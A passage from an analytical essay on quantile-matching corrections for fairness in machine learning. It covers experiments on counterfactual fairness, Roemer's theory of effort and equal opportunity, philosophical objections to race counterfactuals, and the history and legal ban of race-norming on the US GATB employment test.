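The quantile map has the smallest average gap in every dataset, but the measure makes this almost inevitable. It uses the quantile map to create each person's counterfactual record, and the correction then maps the actual and counterfactual records to the same values, so the gap must be zero apart from ties and estimation error. The result confirms that the software works but does not test whether the counterfactuals are right. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 figures for the painkiller programme have a similar weakness.

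The largest gaps are more informative and are far from zero. Even after the quantile correction, at least one person in the income data had a prediction 75 points away from the average for people with similar ranks in another group. Chen and colleagues conclude that the income data probably violate the conditions for both corrections, so no method achieves counterfactual fairness on these data.

In two of the three datasets, which correction looks fairer also depends on how similar the ranks have to be. In the reoffending data, the largest gap is 40 points for the quantile map and 49 for the mean shift if ranks may differ by up to five percentage points, but 78 and 46 if they must be equal. In the income data, the quantile map has the larger gap when ranks may differ (75 against 72) and the smaller one when they must be equal (52 against 87). Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the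 results as mostly consistent across different allowed differences in rank.

Accuracy fell slightly, by at most 1.4 points. It was low for every method, partly because the program drew each decision at random using the predicted probability. For example, if someone has a 60% chance of reoffending, always predicting that they will is right 60% of the time, while predicting it at random with 60% probability is right only 52% of the time.

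Simulations avoid the circularity if the researchers know the true counterfactuals. Chen and colleagues simulated log-normal incomes in a setting where people keep their ranks, so the quantile map gives the right answer. The quantile correction reduced the average gap to zero, while the mean shift did not. This is a fair test of the mathematics under that assumption. When many people reached the maximum test score, neither correction achieved counterfactual fairness.

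*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025) includes an "oracle" policy as a benchmark for decisions repeated over time. The oracle receives the true counterfactual states and rewards instead of estimates. Comparing a practical policy with it separates the unfairness that comes from estimating counterfactuals from any that would remain with perfect knowledge. The paper measures unfairness as the share of decisions that would differ if the person's attribute were different, averaged over time, for the pair of groups with the highest share. Researchers can build an oracle only if they specify how everyone's counterfactual values arise, so its results also depend on that specification.

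### Testing past decisions for discrimination

Chen and colleagues also use corrected data to test decisions that an organisation has already made. The analyst corrects everyone's inputs, then checks whether decisions still depend on the protected attribute among people with the same corrected inputs. Write Y for the decision, S for the group and P for the corrected inputs. The decisions are counterfactually fair if and only if

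Y is independent of S, given P

The reasoning is that two people with the same corrected inputs have the same noise terms, so each has the record the other would have had in the other group. If a lender approves 80% of such people in one group and 70% in the other, changing an applicant's group would change their chance of approval. The theorem requires the same conditions as the quantile correction, and continuous inputs must also have no gaps in their distributions, so that a corrected value corresponds to only one original value in each group.

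The test classifies more decisions as discriminatory than many people would. In the running example, someone in group 0 with a score of 530 and someone in group 1 with 600 both have a corrected score of 565. A lender that approves everyone with an uncorrected score above 550 rejects the first and accepts the second. The test classifies this as unfair, even though the lender treats equal scores equally, because the test includes the group's effect on scores. An analyst who considers that effect acceptable would have to leave the scores uncorrected.

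The test can also miss unfairness if people would rank differently in the other group. Suppose a lender accepts the top fifth of each group. People with the same corrected score get the same decision, so the lender passes. But if r is 0.5, about 56% of those it accepts would not have been in the top fifth of the other group.

In simulations with fair decisions, the test wrongly reported unfairness about 5% of the time, which matches the chosen significance level. It detected unfair decisions more often as the unfairness or the sample size increased.

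The general test was impractical for the large loan dataset, so Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of the lender's decisions on the corrected inputs and the applicant's group. They divided applicants by sex and at the age of 28. For someone with average corrected inputs, the predicted approval rates were:

| | Under 28 | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Men | 89.9% | 94.6% |

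The test rejected fairness with a p-value of almost zero. With more than 200,000 applications, even small differences produce a tiny p-value, so the approval rates are more informative. They suggest a disadvantage for younger applicants, especially men, and almost no difference between older men and women.

Calling these differences discrimination requires further assumptions. The regression may not correctly describe how the lender used salary, phone records and the other inputs. Chen and colleagues also note that they lacked some of the variables available to the lender. If younger applicants differed on one of those variables for reasons other than an effect of age, the test could indicate unfairness where there was none.

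### The law school comparison

Rosenblatt and Witter compared six ways of predicting first-year law school grades. They divided students into four groups by race and sex and used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether some groups tend to rank above others. A small p-value is evidence against demographic parity.

| Predictor | Prediction error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with race and sex | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
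| Regression without race and sex | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Correction for normal distributions | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Quantile correction | 0.921 | 0.998 |
| Inferred knowledge only | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Exam and grades with race and sex effects removed | 0.908 | below 0.001 |

The quantile correction increased the full regression's error by about 5%, compared with 6% for the predictor based on inferred knowledge. Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the two simple corrections outperform the three methods they modelled on Kusner and colleagues' work. They report similar results on loan data and simulated health data.

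The table only partly supports this conclusion. The corrections had lower errors than two of the three methods, but higher errors than the predictor with race and sex effects removed. Among the predictors that show no sign of violating demographic parity, the corrections are the most accurate. The corrections equalise the groups by design, so their high p-values were almost guaranteed. The test can also miss differences in spread. The table does not establish counterfactual fairness either. Rosenblatt and Witter did not estimate how the corrected predictions would change if a student belonged to another group, and relied instead on the theorem that Silva disputes.

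Silva also disputes that the other three predictors represent the original methods. The regression without race and sex is fairness through unawareness, which the 2017 paper presented as inadequate. He says he doesn't understand what the version with race and sex effects removed does.

Silva objects that the main pattern in the rank plot of 40 Black men was inevitable. The two corrections would keep the men in the full regression's order even if its predictions were random. He calls it "entirely expected" that the other predictors rank the men differently.

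For one of those predictors, though, a different order is surprising. The version with race and sex effects removed subtracts from each exam score and grade average the part that race and sex predict, then uses the remainders to predict first-year grades. If both steps use ordinary least squares with the same race and sex terms as the full regression, the exam scores and earlier grades get the same weights as in that regression. The subtracted amounts are the same for all Black men, so this predictor should rank them in the same order as the full regression. The unstable order that Rosenblatt and Witter report for it therefore probably comes from how they fitted it, and is not evidence that removing the effects of race and sex changes the order within a group.

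## Whether within-group rank is the right thing to preserve

Experiments can show how well a method recovers people's ranks, but not whether people ought to keep them. An analyst who doubts that a woman would have held the same rank as a man could still believe that she deserves the same treatment as the man who holds that rank. The moral argument for this belief has four premises:

1. People are not responsible for belonging to their group, or for how its scores compare with another group's.
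2. People are responsible for what sets them apart from other members of their group.
3. Within-group rank measures what sets them apart.
4. People who have done equally well in what they are responsible for deserve equal treatment.

If all four are true, people with equal ranks in different groups deserve equal treatment.

### Roemer's account of effort

In *Equality of opportunity*, the economist John Roemer (2002) develops an argument of this form. He divides the causes of a person's outcome, such as their income, into circumstances, effort and policy. Circumstances are whatever a person can't control, or whatever society chooses not to hold them responsible for, such as their parents' education. Effort covers the actions society does hold them responsible for. People with the same circumstances form a type. Opportunities are equal when outcomes depend on effort and not on type.

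To apply this, Roemer has to compare the efforts of people from different types. Years of schooling is an imperfect measure of effort because children whose schools are well funded tend to stay longer. Roemer argues that the distribution of effort in a type is a fact about the type and not about any individual in it, so a fair measure has to remove its influence.

In Roemer's example, effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. A person with an effort of 1.25 is at the top of the disadvantaged type and has tried very hard. In the advantaged type, the same effort exceeds that of only a quarter of people. Roemer therefore measures effort by a person's rank within their type.

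Nobody can observe effort directly in most data, so he adds two assumptions. Among people of the same type under the same policy, effort accounts for every difference in outcome, and more effort always produces a better outcome. A person's rank on effort is then the same as their rank on the outcome. If Qₜ(p) is the outcome at rank p in type t, equal opportunity requires Qₜ(p) to be the same in every type, which is what a quantile map produces. Real policies can rarely achieve this exactly, so Roemer looks for the policy that maximises

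∫₀¹ minₜ Qₜ(p) dp

This takes the outcome of the worst-off type at each rank and averages these outcomes over all ranks. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) introduced the same measure of effort to research on fair machine learning.

Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, illustrates the idea with Jack, a white man from an advantaged background, and Jill, a black woman from a disadvantaged one. Each is at the 60th percentile of income for their type, so they have made equal efforts, even if Jack studied for many more hours. Plečko and Meinshausen similarly assume that a woman would have held the same rank among men. But their assumption is about what would have happened to the woman, while Roemer's claim is about how much credit Jill deserves, so either could be true without the other.

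### What people are responsible for

Almost everyone would agree that people are not responsible for their race or sex. It is harder to show that they are not at all responsible for how their group's scores compare with another's. In the earlier example of a PhD programme with applicants from two institutions, students at the more selective one may have earned their places through years of work. Ranking them only against their classmates would ignore that work.

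Hild and Voorhoeve, in *Roemer on Equality of Opportunity*, object that Roemer's measure mixes up what people are and are not responsible for whenever the two are correlated. In Roemer's example, the person at the bottom of the advantaged type makes an effort of 1 and their counterpart in the disadvantaged type makes an effort of 0.25, but the measure treats them as equal. That is right if circumstances explain the whole difference of 0.75. If people in the advantaged type freely chose to do some of the extra work, they get no credit for it.

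Roemer defends within-group rank on the grounds that circumstances largely determine people's beliefs and preferences, which in turn determine their effort. But if circumstances only largely determine them, some of the difference between groups may have other causes, and within-group rank removes the entire difference. Roemer also says that his view of Jack and Jill is sensible only with a causal theory of why Jill's circumstances made it harder for her to study. An analyst who applies a quantile map to any gap in the data without such a theory can't rely on his argument.

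The premise that people are responsible for their position within a group is weaker still. Rosenblatt and Witter rely on a version of it when they treat noise terms as within a person's control, but natural talent is an obvious counterexample. Roemer concedes that his method counts anything missing from the list of circumstances as effort. He calls this assumption politically conservative because it leads to less compensation than disadvantaged people are due.

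The omission can matter a great deal. Roemer and his collaborators calculated the income tax rate that would best equalise opportunities for income among young men. With parents' education as the only circumstance, the best rate was 0% in Sweden and 65% in the United States. When they added an estimate of whether each man had an above-average IQ, the rates rose to 26% and 72%.

Age raises a further problem. In his 2024 paper, Roemer argues that children below an age of consent, perhaps 16, are not responsible for what they do, so everything in a person's life up to that age is a circumstance. On this view, students are not responsible for their ranks in an exam taken at 15, and their ranks in a university entrance test a year or two later must also depend heavily on childhood circumstances. Roemer accepts that his view has radical implications and wants governments to invest in early childhood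 so that nearly all children reach 16 with good skills. His theory therefore gives little support to preserving students' ranks on the tests common in fairness research.

Critics also doubt that equal ranks in different groups mean the same thing. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) credits Roemer with avoiding the implausible task of dividing a person's qualifications into effort and circumstance, but says his approach creates an "apples and oranges problem". In *Effort as Responsibility*, Jenkins compares a student at a school in a poor area with one at a top private school, both at the same low percentile for their type. The first has few prospects to work towards and the second has many, so a lack of effort may mean something different in each case.

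Jenkins accepts that a longer list of circumstances could in principle deal with this by including how injustice affects people's sense of what is possible. But he asks whether a person's ability to cope with injustice should count as a circumstance, since we may want to give them credit for it. He also argues that chance shapes people's lives so thoroughly that even differences within a type are not simply the result of choice.

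### Luck and measurement error

Even if people were fully responsible for their effort, their rank would measure it imperfectly. Roemer acknowledges in a footnote that his method is "wanting in not distinguishing between luck and effort".

Suppose effort and luck are independent and normally distributed, and each accounts for half the variance in a score. If we pick two members of a group at random, the one with the higher score will have tried harder three times out of four. The rest of the time, the person who tried less ranks higher because of luck.

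Luck may affect scores more in one group than in the other, in which case equal rank does not imply equal expected effort. Suppose effort explains 80% of the variance in scores in one group and only 20% in the other, perhaps because the test is less reliable for the second group. Two people who are each one standard deviation above their group's mean score have the same rank, 0.84. Their expected effort is 0.89 standard deviations above average in the first group but only 0.45 in the second, so treating them equally does not reward equal effort, even on average.

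### Wealthy and poor members of the same group

A correction for sex or race alone ignores other disadvantages that only some members of the group face. Suppose half the women taking a test come from poor families and have scores spread evenly between 300 and 500, while the other half come from wealthy families and have scores spread evenly between 400 and 600. Men score 100 points more than women from the same background. Grace, from a poor family, scores 480. Helen, from a wealthy one, scores 490.

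| How the analyst ranks and maps the women | Grace's rank | Helen's rank | Grace's corrected score | Helen's corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among all women, onto all men | 0.65 | 0.70 | 580 | 590 |
| Among women of the same background, onto men of that background | 0.90 | 0.45 | 580 | 590 |
| Among women of the same background, onto wealthy men | 0.90 | 0.45 | 680 | 590 |

Grace did better than 90% of women from poor families, while Helen was below average for women from wealthy families. A correction for sex adds 100 points to each woman's score, so Helen stays ahead. Ranking each woman within her own background doesn't change this if the analyst then uses men of the same background as the reference. Grace moves ahead only if the analyst also corrects for wealth by mapping everyone onto wealthy men.

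Each of these corrections gives women and men matching distributions, so the analyst can't use demographic parity between the sexes to choose among them. The choice depends on which disadvantages the analyst thinks should not count against people. Dividing people into groups differently could change the order again. If Helen grew up in a rural area with weak schools, for example, her 490 might be an excellent score for someone from there.

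Finer groups also require more data. Roemer considers five circumstances, which together define 128 types: sex, race, a rural or urban upbringing, four levels of family income and four levels of IQ. With a million people, each type has about 8,000 members on average, which is enough to estimate its distribution well. The German Credit dataset has only 1,000 people, so each type would average about eight members, and ranks within a type would differ in steps of about one eighth.

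There is also no natural place to stop adding circumstances. If the analyst continued until every person had their own type, nobody would have anyone to rank against, and the method would attribute every difference to circumstance. Roemer replies that social science only needs to be approximately right, and that researchers must at some point use intuition to choose circumstances. This is a fair answer for someone comparing national tax systems, but it will be less persuasive to an applicant who loses a place because the university divided people by sex but not by family income.

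A study by Roemer and the economist Julian Betts shows how much the choice of groups can affect policy. They used data on American men who were 16 in the late 1960s, when schools spent about $2,500 per pupil each year in 1989 dollars. They calculated how the same budget would have had to be divided among pupils to equalise opportunities for wages at age 30.

With types based only on parents' education, schools would have spent $5,360 on each of the most disadvantaged pupils and $1,110 on each of the most advantaged. But this would hardly have changed racial inequality. Black men made up 38.1% of the lowest-paid fifth in the data, and would still have made up 35.3% of it. Betts and Roemer then defined types by both race and parents' education:

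| Type | Spending per pupil |
|---|---|
| Black, less educated parents | $8,840 |
| Black, more educated parents | $16,260 |
| White, less educated parents | $2,610 |
| White, more educated parents | $679 |

Roemer concludes that policy probably has to consider race to reduce racial inequality, although he allows that a combination of other characteristics might work instead. In the table, black pupils with more educated parents receive almost twice as much as those with less educated parents, because Betts and Roemer estimated that extra spending did very little for the wages of the latter. So a policy can favour a disadvantaged group while giving less to its poorer members.

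### Whether "the same person with another race" makes sense

The moral argument rests on a comparison between different people, not on the question of what Jill's life would have been like as a white man. Most researchers who use quantile matching want to answer that kind of question, which some philosophers and legal scholars think is confused.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to defining discrimination as the effect of changing the race of an otherwise identical person. She argues that the idea of an otherwise identical person depends on a mistaken view of race as a trait, like skin colour, that could change while everything else about the person stayed the same. This objection is separate from the practical problem that nobody can change a person's race, which experiments get around by swapping the names on job applications.

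Kohler-Hausmann defends a constructivist view, on which racial categories came from centuries of social practices such as slavery, colonisation and segregation. On this view, to belong to a race is to occupy a position in that system, which affects how others interpret a person's other characteristics. She also argues that "discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an act. Identifying discrimination therefore requires a moral theory of what is fair, given what the categories are, and measuring causal effects cannot replace that theory.

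*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the objection to sex and to causal graphs. It revisits the Berkeley admissions data, in which 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted, but the gap disappeared within departments. A standard graph of this case has an arrow from sex to department and another from department to admission. The graph assumes modularity, meaning that one could change the process behind one arrow without disturbing the others.

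Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If women's choice of department is part of what it means to be a woman in that society, an analyst can't separate sex from the choice and then decide whether to treat the department as a resolving variable.

Quantile matching avoids the crudest version of the mistake, because it changes a person's schooling and test scores along with their group instead of holding them fixed. But it keeps their within-group rank, which is supposed to make the corrected record belong to the same person. If race affects what it takes to earn a given school record, then being at the 80th percentile among Black students and being at the 80th percentile among White students may not be a single characteristic that someone could keep when their group changes.

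*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) asks researchers to state what a social category is, and what it means to imagine a person in a different one, before they estimate its effects. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) responds to Kohler-Hausmann by letting other attributes change together with the protected one. To test a woman's complaint of discrimination, it compares her with men who resemble her counterfactual record rather than her actual one. This accounts for the social effects of sex, but the method still needs a way to calculate the counterfactual record.

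Bothmann and colleagues cite Kohler-Hausmann as a reason for changing only the mediators and the outcome. They also state which world they would consider fair, and so supply part of the moral theory she asks for. But their causal graph still separates gender from supposed effects such as savings, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies.

Silva is more dismissive. A familiar argument holds that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause, because race has many components and no single intervention controls them all. Silva calls this a "zombie" argument and repeats another book's remark that several statisticians who deny that race can be a cause have worked for the Educational Testing Service. That organisation has an interest in denying that race affects scores on the SAT, a university admissions test.

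Silva is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, since the components of a composite thing can have effects. But the remark about motives does not show that anyone's reasoning is wrong. The argument he describes is also not quite Kohler-Hausmann's, which does not depend on whether anyone could carry out the intervention.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) give a fuller reply in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, where they compare race to the colour red. If a trained bird pecks at a crimson object, one can say it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Both explanations are causal, but "red" is more abstract because it covers many shades. Race may similarly be an abstract description of many lower-level social and natural features. If so, changing race necessarily means changing some of those features, but race can still be a cause.

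The analyst still has to decide which features to change. Mossé and colleagues regard this as partly a moral judgement and want causal models to make it explicit.

Leavitt (2026) argues in *Which Effect of Race?* that holding everything else equal is a choice, not a requirement of causal reasoning. Suppose a prosecutor reads the file of a Black man arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A researcher could compare the prosecutor's response with the response to a White man arrested there, or to a White man arrested on the wealthy and largely White Upper East Side. The two comparisons measure different effects of race, because only the first holds the neighborhood fixed.

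The choice can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on how Hispanic voters judge political candidates. Voters showed no detectable preference for Hispanic candidates when candidates' other traits were held equal, but did prefer them when those traits varied with ethnicity.

Leavitt's reply succeeds partly because it concerns one decision-maker's responses to two different people, so nobody has to change race. For the same reason, it offers limited help to quantile matching. It explains how a prosecutor's decisions could depend on race but does not identify the White man whom a particular Black man would have been. Mossé and colleagues similarly show how race can cause worse treatment, but not that a person would keep their rank. An analyst can accept both replies and still think there is no fact about what score a given student would have had as a member of another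 race.

### Corrected scores and real prospects

Even if within-group rank measured effort perfectly, equal effort might not justify equal treatment, because a corrected score may mispredict the actual outcome. Silva considers this criticism of counterfactual fairness more fundamental than disputes about causal assumptions. He imagines a business owner who applies for a loan and will face prejudice from the community where the business will operate. A counterfactually fair prediction takes into account how the business would do if the owner belonged to another group, but the owner will have to repay the loan while facing that prejudice.

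Suppose that 80% of such applicants would repay, and that 90% would repay if there were no prejudice. A lender that approves anyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying would reject them on an accurate prediction and accept them on a corrected one. Of every 100 such borrowers, 20 would then default instead of the 10 that the corrected scores imply. If each default costs the lender 5,000, the ten extra defaults cost it 50,000. Those who default also suffer, because they end up in debt and may have missed better alternatives.

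Silva replies that a higher risk of failure does not make failure certain, and that lenders should not be fatalistic about it. He suggests using uncorrected predictions to filter out extreme cases, then ranking the remaining applicants by their fair scores. He prefers this to accepting disadvantaged applicants who fall slightly short of the usual threshold, because it is hard to justify exactly how far short they may fall. But his filter also needs a threshold, and it will tend to exclude more people from the group that faces prejudice.

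His main reply is that the objection depends on the assumption that applicants must bear most of the harm if they fail. Governments and charities could provide funds to reduce what applicants stand to lose, and tax incentives could encourage banks to lend. A demanding university course could admit students from disadvantaged backgrounds and let those who struggle transfer quickly to a more suitable one. In the loan example, a payment of 500 per loan would cover the lender's extra losses, although protecting the borrowers would cost more.

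This is a good reason not to rely on accurate prediction alone, but it justifies corrected scores only if the people who receive them also get support. A bank that used corrected scores without that support would expose its applicants to a risk that doesn't show in the scores.

Roemer's theory has an advantage here, because his policies are meant to change people's outcomes. Extra spending on a child's education can make that child a better-paid adult, while correcting a test score does not change what the student knows.

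Some failures harm people who had no part in the decision. Roemer thinks that early education should aim only to equalise children's achievements, and that medical schools should consider both opportunity and merit. But he would have surgeons qualify on merit alone, because patients depend on their skill immediately. If admitting more disadvantaged students to medical school lowered the quality of surgery, he would conclude that society had to correct the injustice at an earlier age. By the same reasoning, within-group rank is a better basis for deciding who gets a chance to learn than for certifying that someone has learned.

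### Raising one group or lowering the other

An analyst can remove a gap by mapping the lower group onto the higher one or the reverse. Bothmann and colleagues call these choices equally valid from the perspective of fairness, since each removes the effect of gender, and say they differ mainly by a general shift in the level of predictions. The shift does not affect who gets a place when the number of places is fixed, but in other cases people's outcomes depend on the level.

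Suppose judges detained every defendant with a medium or high COMPAS score. Mapping Black defendants' scores onto the White distribution would lower their detention rate from about 58% to the White rate of 33%, while mapping White defendants' scores onto the Black distribution would raise the White rate to 58%. Both corrections achieve demographic parity, but the second does so by detaining about another quarter of White defendants without making anyone better off.

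If the score in the running example is the outcome that matters, Roemer's objective favours raising group 0's scores, which helps people, over lowering group 1's to match. Raising group 0's scores increases the worst-off group's average to 500, whereas lowering group 1's leaves it at about 450. Roemer similarly says that few societies would tax well-off parents for reading to their children, and recommends hiring more staff so that every child has an adult to read to them.

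However, raising one group can cost more than is available. With the school budget of the late 1960s, Betts and Roemer's policy based on parents' education would have cut spending on the most advantaged pupils from $2,500 to $1,110 each. They calculated that equalising opportunities without leaving any group below $2,500 per pupil would have required raising the budget to about $4,330 per pupil.

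The right direction also depends on why the gap exists. If girls score lower because their schools did not teach part of the syllabus, raising their scores estimates what they would have achieved if they had been taught all of it, as they should have been. If one university inflates its students' marks, lowering those marks takes away nothing the students had earned.

Many gaps have both kinds of cause. In those cases, a target between the two groups lowers some people's outcomes to raise others', as in the earlier salary example. Whether the majority candidates who lose salary have a fair complaint depends on whether their original salaries included an unfair advantage, which can't be determined from their rank among majority candidates.

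## The same calculation in employment testing and the law

From 1981 to 1990, the US Employment Service ranked job applicants within their own racial groups, which is the first half of the quantile map. The Service is a branch of the Department of Labor that supports state employment offices. Many of those offices gave job seekers its General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests of reasoning, perception and dexterity.

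### Equal scores, different percentiles

The practice grew out of a tension in civil rights law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans disparate treatment in employment, which means treating someone differently because of their race, sex or another listed characteristic. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII also covers disparate impact, so an employer could be liable for a test that screened out a larger share of one group, unless the test was related to the job. Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* reports that Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below White applicants on the GATB, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Employers who hired by raw score therefore risked a lawsuit.

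The Employment Service responded with "within-group scoring", which critics called race-norming. It gave state offices separate conversion tables for Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else (mostly White and Asian people). An office calculated an applicant's raw score for each of five job families, looked up the score's percentile within the applicant's own group, and referred people to employers in order of percentile.

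The table shows what happened to a raw score of 300. The bookkeeper figures come from *Civil Rights* (1991), a critical article in Reason magazine, and the others from the Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy*.

| Job | Black applicant | Hispanic applicant | White applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper in agriculture or manufacturing | 59 | 41 | 42 |
| Machinist, cabinetmaker or toolmaker | 79 | 62 | 39 |
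| Bookkeeper | 83 | 67 | 45 |
| Accountant, nurse, engineer or editor | 87 | 74 | 47 |

The conversion usually favoured Black and Hispanic applicants, but a Hispanic applicant for a helper's job received one point less than a White applicant with the same raw score.

These tables convert scores into ranks, and matching the ranks in two groups' tables gives the quantile map. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 report on the GATB, the 70th percentile in one job family was a raw score of 283 for Black applicants and 327 for the "other" group. The quantile map would send 283 to 327. An office that reported mapped scores such as 327 instead of percentiles such as 70 would have referred the same people in the same order.

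The accuracy of the ranks depended on the samples behind them, and the Employment Service had built its tables from workers who took the test in earlier studies, not from current applicants. The report illustrates a further problem with two imaginary jobs. Minority workers score 6 points less than majority workers on average in each job, but 7 points less when the jobs are pooled, because a larger share of minority than majority workers hold the job with the lower scores. An adjustment of 7 points would be too large for applicants to either job.

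Applicants did not know about the conversion. Reason describes a handout that told them a score of 50 meant they had beaten 49% of test-takers nationwide. Employers received an explanation of the method, but not the applicant's group or the conversion tables. The 1989 report, which supported adjusting scores, called the failure to inform applicants deceptive.

### An argument about prediction errors

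In 1986 the Justice Department challenged the practice as illegal discrimination against White applicants. The two departments agreed that the Employment Service would stop expanding it until a National Academy of Sciences committee had reviewed it. In its 1989 report, the committee recommended that some adjustment continue.

The committee was concerned with who is harmed when a test predicts job performance badly. It did not argue that a Black applicant who scored 283 would have scored 327 if they had been White. In one example, supervisors rated the work of 91 White and 45 Black employed carpenters, and the committee applied a pass mark to the carpenters' test scores. The last column shows Gottfredson's simulation of what an adjustment would do.

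| | White carpenters | Black carpenters | Black carpenters after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed | 60 | 8 | 14 |
| Good workers who failed | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor workers who passed | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Poor workers who failed | 11 | 24 | 12 |

Before adjustment, the test failed 15% of the good White workers and 50% of the good Black workers, which the committee considered unfair. But among those who passed, 13% of White workers and 38% of Black workers were poor at the job, so by this measure the test was too generous to Black workers. The committee explained that a test can meet both standards only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same distribution of scores and performance.

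A weak test produces this conflict even if a given score predicts the same performance in every group. Measure scores and performance in standard deviations, and write ρ for the correlation between them within each group. If the groups' average scores differ by m, their average performance differs by only ρm. Among people who perform equally well, average scores still differ by

m − ρ × ρm = (1 − ρ²)m

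The committee estimated ρ at about 0.3 for the GATB, so the test scores of equally good workers from the two groups differed by 91% of the full gap, m. Adding 0.91m to each minority score would remove that difference. Within-group scoring adds m, which is nearly the same. For a much better test, with a ρ of 0.8, the committee's formula would justify closing only 36% of the gap.

Unlike a counterfactual correction, the committee's argument did not depend on what anyone would have scored in another group, so it did not require rank preservation. Its case for adjusting scores also weakens as the test predicts performance better, whereas a counterfactual correction would close the whole gap however accurate the test was.

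The committee also estimated the effects of adjustment. If employers saw the top 20% of majority applicants, they would see only 4% of minority applicants under raw-score ranking, but 20% under within-group scoring. Within-group scoring would lower the correlation between scores and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20, or from 0.23 to 0.18 if raw scores slightly overpredicted Black workers' performance. The committee thought this loss small, though it would matter more to an employer with 10 or 20 candidates for each opening.

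It recommended that offices consider referring everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted score. Employers would see each applicant's group, percentile within that group, and chance of being an above-average worker. This would show them that applicants with the same within-group percentile can differ in predicted performance. For example, if two applicants were each at the middle of their own group, that chance might be 40% for a Black applicant and 50% for someone in the "other" group.

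Gottfredson, who opposed race-norming, accused the committee of presenting a political choice as a scientific one. The committee accepted that low scorers of every race risk being wrongly rejected, but every Black and Hispanic applicant received the adjustment and nobody else did. In her simulation, 5 of the 29 Black workers who performed poorly on the job passed without the adjustment, and 17 passed with it. She is right that statistics cannot determine whether wrongly rejecting good workers matters more than wrongly accepting poor ones. But ranking by raw score, which rejects half the good Black carpenters, also depends on a judgment about which error matters more.

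### The ban of 1991

In the summer of 1990, a government whistle-blower gave the conversion tables to a newspaper in Richmond, Virginia. After a public outcry, Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole announced a two-year suspension of the test. Gottfredson writes that the sponsors of a civil rights bill then before Congress were already denying that it would lead to quotas, and that they accepted a ban on race-norming with almost no opposition. The Labor Department still considered the GATB valid and set aside money to improve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

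Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 added the ban to Title VII as section 703(l). When selecting or referring people for a job or promotion, an employer or employment agency may not do any of the following because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin:

- "adjust the scores of" an employment-related test
- "use different cutoff scores for" such a test
- "otherwise alter the results of" such a test

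*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) explains that the ban applies even when an employer has a good business reason or wants to help a disadvantaged group. It cites a 2001 appeals court ruling that equalising the average scores of racial groups, or adding ten points to every Black candidate's score, would violate the ban, so the mean shift is legally no safer than the quantile map.

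Courts have been more tolerant of separate standards for each group on physical tests. Bent describes an appeals court that accepted a standard of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women, on the grounds that the two were equally demanding. That reasoning resembles the argument for within-group rank, but the court based it on physiological differences between the sexes, so it gives little support to norming an aptitude test.

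The US Supreme Court considered a related tactic in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of its firefighter promotion exams because White candidates did much better. On the captain's exam, 64% of White candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and Hispanic candidates. The Court reasoned that if an employer can't rescore a test by race, it can't take the larger step of discarding the results for racial reasons, unless it has strong evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact. Grouping similar scores together after the exam to make minority scores look higher would also have been illegal. But the Court said that employers may consider how to make a test fair to every group before they give it.

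### Which corrections the ban reaches

The legal problem is clearest when quantile matching is applied to a finished hiring score. An employer that maps Black applicants' test scores onto the White distribution is adjusting the results of an employment test by race. Mapping everyone onto the pooled distribution has the same problem, because the adjustment still depends on each applicant's group. So does leaving the scores alone and hiring the top tenth of each group, because this uses different cut-offs for different groups.

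It is harder to say whether the ban covers corrected inputs. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) suggests group norming for inputs such as biased employee evaluations. If an input is itself a test score, the ban appears to apply directly. Years of schooling and past salary are not obviously tests, but a court might treat the whole algorithm that scores applicants as a test. Bent argues that algorithms designed to counteract bias should survive the ban, but a scholar's argument does not have the force of a ruling.

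A fairness correction that avoided section 703(l) would still be subject to the general ban on disparate treatment. The 1991 Act makes an employer liable if race or sex was a "motivating factor" in an employment decision, even if other factors contributed. Bent points out that a rejected applicant who obtained the program in a lawsuit could run it with and without the fairness correction. If she would have got the job without the correction, she would have strong evidence that race affected the decision.

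Quantile matching is especially vulnerable to this kind of test. In the running example, the correction raises a score of 530 to 600 for an applicant in group 0 but leaves it at 530 for an applicant in group 1. A court would probably compare two applicants with the same actual record and different groups. The correction treats those applicants differently by design, so a predictor can be counterfactually fair and still be illegal.

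Correcting only the training data is easier to defend. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) found that companies selling hiring software used protected attributes to build their models but not to score applicants. They removed inputs that widened the gap between groups until selection rates met the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The law discourages within-group scoring, although the paper notes that it may in theory be the best way to equalise selection rates because it keeps the ranking within each group. It may also preserve more accuracy than removing inputs, which can discard useful information.

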